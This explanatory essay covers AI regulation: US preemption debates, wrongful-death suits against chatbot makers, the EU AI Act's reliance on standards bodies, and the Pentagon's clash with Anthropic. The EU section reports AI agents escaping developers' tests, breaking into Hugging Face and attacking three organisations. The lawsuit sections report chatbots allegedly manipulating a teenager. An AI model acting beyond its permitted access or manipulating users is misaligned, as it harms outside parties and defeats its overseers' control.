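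In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to preempt state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September paired preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

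None of these proposals had become law by early December. The November elections brought in members who want stricter regulation, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) points out that their bills will have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the elections could lead to a federal standard, but that state laws will still vary.

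### One national standard or none

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules cost companies money and confuse everyone. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute draws this lesson from earlier digital technologies. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (2026), he insists that a federal law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" to help consumers and industry.

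So far, though, state laws on frontier safety differ only modestly. New York copied most of California's text, and a developer can satisfy both states' incident-reporting deadlines by meeting New York's. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI regulation as a whole, where states have passed many unrelated laws on subjects such as employment, housing and insurance.

A better argument for national rules is that the risks are national. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may live anywhere, and Californians have no special claim to decide how much of that risk other Americans should bear. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations. The National Governors Association accepts part of this argument.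 Stanciuc (2026), in *'Humans must stay in control'*, reported in November that it wants a federal framework for national risks and a continued role for the states in protecting consumers, workers and children. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is presumably a national risk, so the governors would leave the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act to the federal government.

These are good arguments for a federal rule, but they don't justify removing the state laws before there is one. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), Rubenstein argues that states have a political opportunity, and a moral duty, to protect their residents unless Congress acts. In his earlier article, he accepted that a single national policy has some appeal but thought the country was nowhere near agreeing on what it should achieve. Until the country agrees, he prefers an untidy system in which no single institution controls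 the outcome.

A commentary from the legal research institute LawAI responds to three scholars who favour federal law and a ban on state action. It argues that rejecting a state law in favour of a federal one makes sense only if you can describe the better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it.

Let S be the value to the public of the state rules, F the value of a federal rule that would replace them, and p the chance that Congress passes one. Banning state rules first yields pF on average. Leaving them in place until Congress acts yields pF + (1 − p)S, which is larger whenever the state rules do some good and Congress might fail to act. Supporters of an immediate ban must therefore believe either that the state rules do more harm than good (S is negative) or that the ban itself would make a good federal law more likely.

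Londono's warnings about cost support the first belief. The second seems doubtful, because much of the industry wants preemption from Congress, and companies that already had it would have less reason to accept new federal duties in return. Some companies are spending heavily to get it. OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that campaigns for preemption, while the company's top strategist promotes a state-by-state route he calls "reverse federalism", according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

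Defenders of preemption can fairly reply that it would not remove every law that applies to AI. Their bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, which might include ordinary negligence law. Experts disagree about what the phrase means, but it most likely excludes a law like SB 53 that targets AI specifically, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains. Victims might still be able to sue after being harmed, but no state could require a developer to publish its safety plans beforehand.

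AI safety laws in California and New York already let state officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, provided the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. If the federal rules later become weaker, the officials must withdraw that acceptance. A federal preemption law could avoid a regulatory gap in the same way, by displacing state safety duties only once an equivalent federal duty was in force.

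### The four questions

Congress can set safety duties for frontier models, and so can the states unless Congress bars them from doing so. The president can sue the states, pressure them and propose a bill, but he can't cancel their laws.

Newsom referred the question to others in 2024 and helped decide it in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have now decided what developers must disclose. In California and New York, developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, and they must give an answer because the law requires their frameworks to include thresholds. The arrangement therefore isn't buck-passing as defined here, but it has the same weakness as the FAA's delegation to Boeing, which is that the people deciding are not independent of the company that profits.

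In the meantime, developers release models under rules they wrote themselves. The two legislatures chose this arrangement openly and can change it next year. Preemption without a federal standard would move that choice from them to Congress, which has no duty to make it. The Supreme Court told the states that lost *American Electric Power* to rely on EPA's power, and they face a similar gap now that EPA proposes to disclaim it.

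## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Even if Congress preempted state AI laws, it might leave ordinary negligence law in place, and courts are already applying that law to chatbots. Parents whose children died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots have sued the companies that made them. Their suits raise the question of what a general-purpose chatbot must do when a minor talks about suicide, which regulators, legislators and the companies had all faced in some form.

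When a user shows signs of suicidal intent, a chatbot could give the number of a crisis line, keep talking, end the conversation, or alert a parent or the police. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### What regulators, legislators and companies did

In November 2025 the FDA's outside advisers met to discuss chatbots that companies sell as treatments for conditions such as depression. But companies offer general-purpose chatbots as assistants or entertainment, so the FDA had no power over them unless it could show that a company really intended a medical use.

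The FTC had more freedom to act. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't set requirements for how chatbots must behave. The FTC can also sue over practices that are unfair to children, though the law generally lets the agency decide whether to do so.

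That same month, a Senate subcommittee heard from bereaved parents. One of them, Megan Garcia (2025), testified that chatbots built to seem human had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, Sewell Setzer. Within weeks, senators introduced two bills. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court, leaving judges and juries to decide how a safe chatbot behaves. In May 2026, Jamison and Chelle (2026) wrote in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that Congress had still not acted.

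California did pass a law, SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars a company from running a *companion chatbot* without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, a definition that probably covers ChatGPT. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

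SB 243 leaves the rest of the protocol to the company, much as California's law on frontier models lets developers write their own frameworks. It does not specify whether the chatbot should stop talking or whether anyone should call a parent. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages, so courts will have to decide what counts as an adequate protocol. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He thought it might amount to a total ban for minors.

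The two companies, both defending lawsuits at the time, gave the most specific answers. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Character Technologies went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November.

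### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Garcia had sued Character Technologies in October 2024, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character's technology and rehired the founders. Her son was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He died in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

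On negligence, the defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law usually imposes that duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of her son. Conway found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they had to reduce it or take precautions.

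The product liability claims were harder, because courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway separated the app's design from its content, so Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and over the programming that gave characters human mannerisms, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* found extensive precedent for their claim that courts dismiss suits over harmful speech, even where a minor has died. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they are. She left the question open, so Garcia's lawyer overstated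 the ruling in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) by saying that a court had ruled for the first time that AI chat is not speech.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He thinks that stringing words together is speech, and that the line between design and content is illusory because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. An age check is plausibly a design feature, but whether a chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal teenager, and in what words, looks a lot like content. Conway's product liability ruling may therefore not cover that central question, though her negligence ruling could.

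No appeals court ruled on these questions. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and Conway dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court filings did not disclose the terms. Other judges can consider Conway's opinion but don't have to follow it.

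### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August, alleging wrongful death, negligence and defective design. The parents say OpenAI had technology that could cut off a conversation and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

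OpenAI's formal answer, filed that November, denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. In effect, the company was placing responsibility on Adam and his parents. If its count is right, ChatGPT repeatedly took the one specific step that SB 243 now requires when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. His parents argue that this was nowhere near enough.

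No jury has yet chosen between these accounts. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026) included cases from San Diego, Los Angeles and Alameda counties. The lawyers described eight of the cases in their motion. Five of those involve deaths but only two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other minor was 17. Even a verdict in one of the remaining cases might do little to settle what chatbot companies owe children.

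By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. MLex reported that Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

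Other courts are hearing parts of the same dispute. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the deaths of a man who killed himself and his mother, finding that the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone because it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

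State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida's in June 2026 and followed by those of eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. Texas sued in October too (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. This charge concerns the truth of OpenAI's advertising, and a company could partly address it by promising less.

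### Section 230 and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Courts might never have reached these questions if chatbot companies had the legal protection that social media companies have long relied on. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider of an online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory video on YouTube, the victim can sue the user but generally not YouTube.

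The Supreme Court had a chance to define the limits of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State terrorists in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. They said Section 230 protects hosting a video but not recommending it.

At the argument, several justices doubted that they were the right people to decide. Justice Kagan said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and asked whether the matter belonged to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested keeping the lower courts' reading of the law and leaving it to Congress, which could weigh the economic consequences, to change it. But Kagan had also said that every other industry has to bear the costs of its conduct, and that it was unclear why technology companies should be exempt.

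Three months later the justices declined to address Section 230. They had just ruled in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the Gonzalez family would probably lose however the Court read Section 230. Courts normally avoid questions that won't change the result, so this was not really buck-passing. But it left the law unchanged, and Congress did not have to respond.

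At the argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's material, and that Section 230 would not protect what it writes. His remark was not a ruling, but the wording of the statute supports it, because a company that is even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of that information. A chatbot company could reply that the output derives from its users' prompts and from text that other people wrote, but this seems weak when the chatbot composes a new message to a teenager.

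The defendants in *Garcia* relied on the First Amendment instead, so Conway did not have to decide the point. The nearest ruling is *Bouck*, where a judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling binds no other court and may not survive an appeal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concludes that the outcome increasingly depends on how plaintiffs frame their claims. Plaintiffs who attack a product's design do better than those who attack what it published. This encourages lawyers to describe a harmful conversation as a design defect, even when that isn't the most natural description.

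### What a tort suit can and cannot decide

In a tort suit, a court decides whether a particular defendant wrongfully caused a particular injury, and what it should pay. A jury in *Raine* would look at one teenager's conversations and at what OpenAI knew in 2025. If the jury found OpenAI negligent, it would not have to say which precaution would have been enough. OpenAI could take the verdict as a reason to cut off conversations, call parents or stop serving minors.

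Tort suits also mostly come after the harm, though there are exceptions. In April 2026, a woman who said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her persuaded a California judge to order OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But she could name the person who threatened her, while the parents of a teenager who has not yet confided in a chatbot have nothing comparable to show a judge.

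Most suits settle. A private settlement pays the family and may well change what the company does, but it does not establish what the law requires of anyone else. Settlements with states can do more. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026 over harm to young users and committed to new safeguards. California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) noted that the deal does not bind individual plaintiffs but could affect how they argue their cases. A similar deal with OpenAI could include a protocol for conversations about suicide. A few attorneys general and the company's lawyers would negotiate that protocol, without a vote in any legislature.

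### Are courts the right place for these rules?

There is a good case for letting courts decide these questions. Judges have made the rules of negligence for centuries, usually because a new technology had hurt somebody before a legislature acted, and legislatures can change rules they dislike. Jamison and Chelle add that rules made case by case can adapt and don't lock in early guesses about how AI will develop. Litigation also forces companies to hand over internal documents that few legislators ever see. Above all, a judge has to rule on a case that is properly brought, while Congress can hold a hearing and then take no action.

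Kagan's modesty in *Gonzalez* is less persuasive here. A broad ruling on recommendations could have affected almost every website. Deciding whether a company took reasonable care with a product used by children is much closer to what courts do every day.

Critics answer that judges know too little about the technology. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms about AI are still forming, and that Congress should set clear federal rules. That may be good advice for Congress, but a judge who agrees with it must still rule on Garcia's case.

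The more serious objection is that companies respond to the risk of being sued long before a court rules, and their lawyers then set safety policy where nobody else can examine it. Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for minors without a court order. This may have protected some teenagers, but it also took the chats away from those who found them comforting, and neither group had a say in the decision.

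The risk of lawsuits is also lopsided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teenagers a year die after using a chatbot that keeps talking and urges them to get help, while four die after using one that gives a hotline number and ends the conversation, because some of them then talk to nobody. The first chatbot leaves long transcripts for a jury to read, while the second leaves so little that a lawyer would struggle to show it caused any of the four deaths. A company that wanted to minimise lawsuits would choose the second. Nobody knows whether the real numbers look like this, and a jury deciding one family's case can't easily find out.

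Courts could reduce this bias by giving companies credit for reasonable precautions. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case, a Georgia judge counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output as evidence that it was not negligent. SB 243 also helps by requiring companies to publish their protocols, so that doctors and parents can at least criticise them. Neither measure shows which protocol saves the most lives. An agency with medical expertise and a duty to study the evidence could try to find out, but no legislature has given one that job.

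### The four questions

Congress and the states had the power to decide what a chatbot must do when a minor talks about suicide. The FTC had some power, and the FDA had very little unless a company offered its chatbot as treatment. Courts could decide individual cases once families sued.

California required a protocol and a referral to a crisis service, and left the rest of the question to companies and courts. Congress held a hearing and considered bills, one of which would also send the question to courts. The families did more than any institution to bring it before a judge.

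Courts could act and had to rule on the cases before them, so they were better institutions to pass a question to than Congress was in the climate cases. But a court's duty to rule lasts only as long as the dispute, and in *Garcia* the parties ended the dispute before trial.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Character Technologies decided how their chatbots behaved. No California statute required them to have a protocol until January 2026, nine months after Adam Raine died.

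## The EU AI Act and its reliance on standards bodies

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a general AI law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of it through its AI Office. But many of the Act's duties are broad, and working out what they require falls largely to private standards bodies and the companies that sell AI.

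The Act bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for *high-risk* systems. Some of these do sensitive work listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Others are components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

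Article 9 of the Act requires a company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, to identify the software's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as is technically feasible. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who makes that judgment or set a limit on acceptable risk.

EU product law has left such details to standards since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", and the Commission asks standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications called *harmonised standards*. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators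 must assume the company complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards on May 22, 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025. In the first request, the Commission asked for a continuous risk management process to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not for a limit on the risk that remains.

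A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, is writing the standards. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, comes from a working group led by an association that represents small businesses. Euronews (2025) reported JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, as saying that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. He added that a system could carry the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules, and still be biased. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, focuses on process in this way. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable level.

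Suppose the screening software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Under a standard on the ISO model, the company would have to measure the gap, set a limit for it and record its reasons. The software would pass if the company set the limit at five percentage points, but the company would have to improve it if the limit were two. For most uses listed in the annex, including recruitment, the company also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the system before it goes on sale.

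The company chooses the threshold unless the final standard sets limits. A national regulator can dispute that choice once the product is on the market, and discrimination law also restricts it.

The European Commission could press for a stricter standard. Its checklist for reviewing standards includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and a demanding reviewer might conclude that a missing limit leaves such room. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law and the proper procedure.

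### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 30, 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In its reply to the Ombudsman, which she dates to February 12, 2026, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged the two bodies to act. It had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were deficient.

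On November 19, 2025, the European Commission asked legislators for more time by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The proposal also set final dates after which the duties would apply regardless. Until those dates, when the duties took legal effect would have depended partly on the progress of a private standards committee.

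Parliament and the Council rejected the movable start and agreed on a fixed timeline, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
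| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the annex | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement was partly meant to ensure that companies have standards, common specifications and guidelines before their duties begin, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The law scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. She believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that delaying the requirements doesn't fix this.

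The fixed dates are still an improvement on the Commission's proposal, because legislators chose them and can be held accountable for the choice. But the delay has a lasting drawback, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling its screening software in 2027 instead of 2028 may therefore never have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

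### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

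No harmonised standards covered these duties when they began, so the Act provided for a code of practice as a substitute. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that refuse must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

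The Commission issued guidelines the same month on who has to comply. For example, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The safety chapter treats acceptable risk much as the rules for high-risk systems do. Each signatory must define tiers of risk, state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and hold back a model that fails them. The developer sets the threshold, as in California. California's attorney general can mainly punish a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but the AI Office can examine a model itself and require its provider to reduce the risk.

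The AI Office needs the capacity to use that power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify what developers report about computing power and test results.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

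Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine providers up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright that month, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* called the first use of these powers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

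He was responding to a question about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

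Sources told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, but the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Act's research exemption could be an obstacle, because both incidents happened during tests. The sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

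If the exemption covers them, developers will decide for themselves how safely to test a model before release, which is when these two incidents occurred. The Commission would be right not to claim a power it lacks, but only a court can settle how far the exemption reaches, and it can do so only if the Commission brings a case and the company contests it.

### Should private bodies write these rules?

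The main objection to harmonised standards is that private committees write rules with legal force, yet the public can't vote the members out and may not know who they are. The Court of Justice made this objection more serious in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). A contractor had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone that swelled and cracked the floors. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because the standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It noted that the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work closely and publishes the references that give them legal effect.

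That reasoning is in tension with the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), which told the campaign group that the Commission is "not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC write them. When the Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott*, the Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the finished standards, but said the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. The clarification is reasonable. The Commission will have to answer for any standard it approves, much as the FCC answers for the charge that a private company calculates for it.

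People also need to be able to read the law, but standards bodies sell their standards. The Commission refused, on copyright grounds, to give two non-profit groups copies of four standards on toys and nickel. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice held that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the Commission's grounds for refusing.

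The ruling covers finished standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out in May 2026 that it left open whether the public may also see the minutes and the lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect, so the ruling does not cover them. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but outsiders can't see who argued for which clause or who those people work for.

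Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. A year later it cited a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Neither count is easy to check, because an independent expert may have corporate clients and the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each person.

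Defenders of the system reply that legislators and officials lack the necessary expertise. Turning a legal duty into a test takes engineers, and many of them work in industry. The companies that will use a standard also know whether it is practical. The Commission pays consumer groups, trade unions and others to take part as well. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. These officials should understand the standards they are approving better than the FAA understood MCAS.

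Engineers' expertise is a strong reason to let them decide how to measure the gap between men and women in the screening example. It gives them, or the company, much less claim to decide how big a gap society should tolerate, because engineering training doesn't teach that.

The first AI standards were so late that Parliament and the Council amended the law to allow more time for them. Later revisions may be faster. Defenders of relying on standards also usually argue that it saves time, because experts can revise a standard without asking Parliament to amend a law.

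The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she says the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her suggestions are not binding. The Commission has meanwhile proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

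### The four questions

Parliament and the Council had the power to limit the risk that a high-risk system may pose, but they required only that the remaining risk be acceptable. The Commission then referred the technical details to CEN and CENELEC, whose usual methods let each provider set the threshold for acceptable risk. If the standards fail, the Commission can write common specifications.

CEN and CENELEC had the expertise and accepted the request, but they are private bodies that could have refused it. The Commission could do little more than urge them on when they ran late. The referral is still closer to principled deference than EPA's referrals to Congress, because the Commission can take the work back. From December 2027, providers will have to judge the risk, and they have the information to do so. They also profit from a lenient judgment, as Boeing did when its employees acted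 for the FAA. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can challenge such a judgment but may choose not to.

Until December 2027, companies can sell recruitment software in the EU without meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. The standards bodies' delay contributed to this, but Parliament and the Council set the date in law.

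## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, whether the armed forces could use Anthropic's model Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans depended in early 2026 on a contract clause. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow those two uses, and the government declared the company a national security risk.

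### From a contract clause to a security risk

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

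That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services |
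| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk |
| March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memo on the risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
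| March 4 | Anthropic receives notice; Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said he might exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, a threat that is hard to reconcile with the first.

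His announcement on February 27 also went further than the formal determination. It barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that ban.

### Who each side thought should decide

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

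Amodei said he agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

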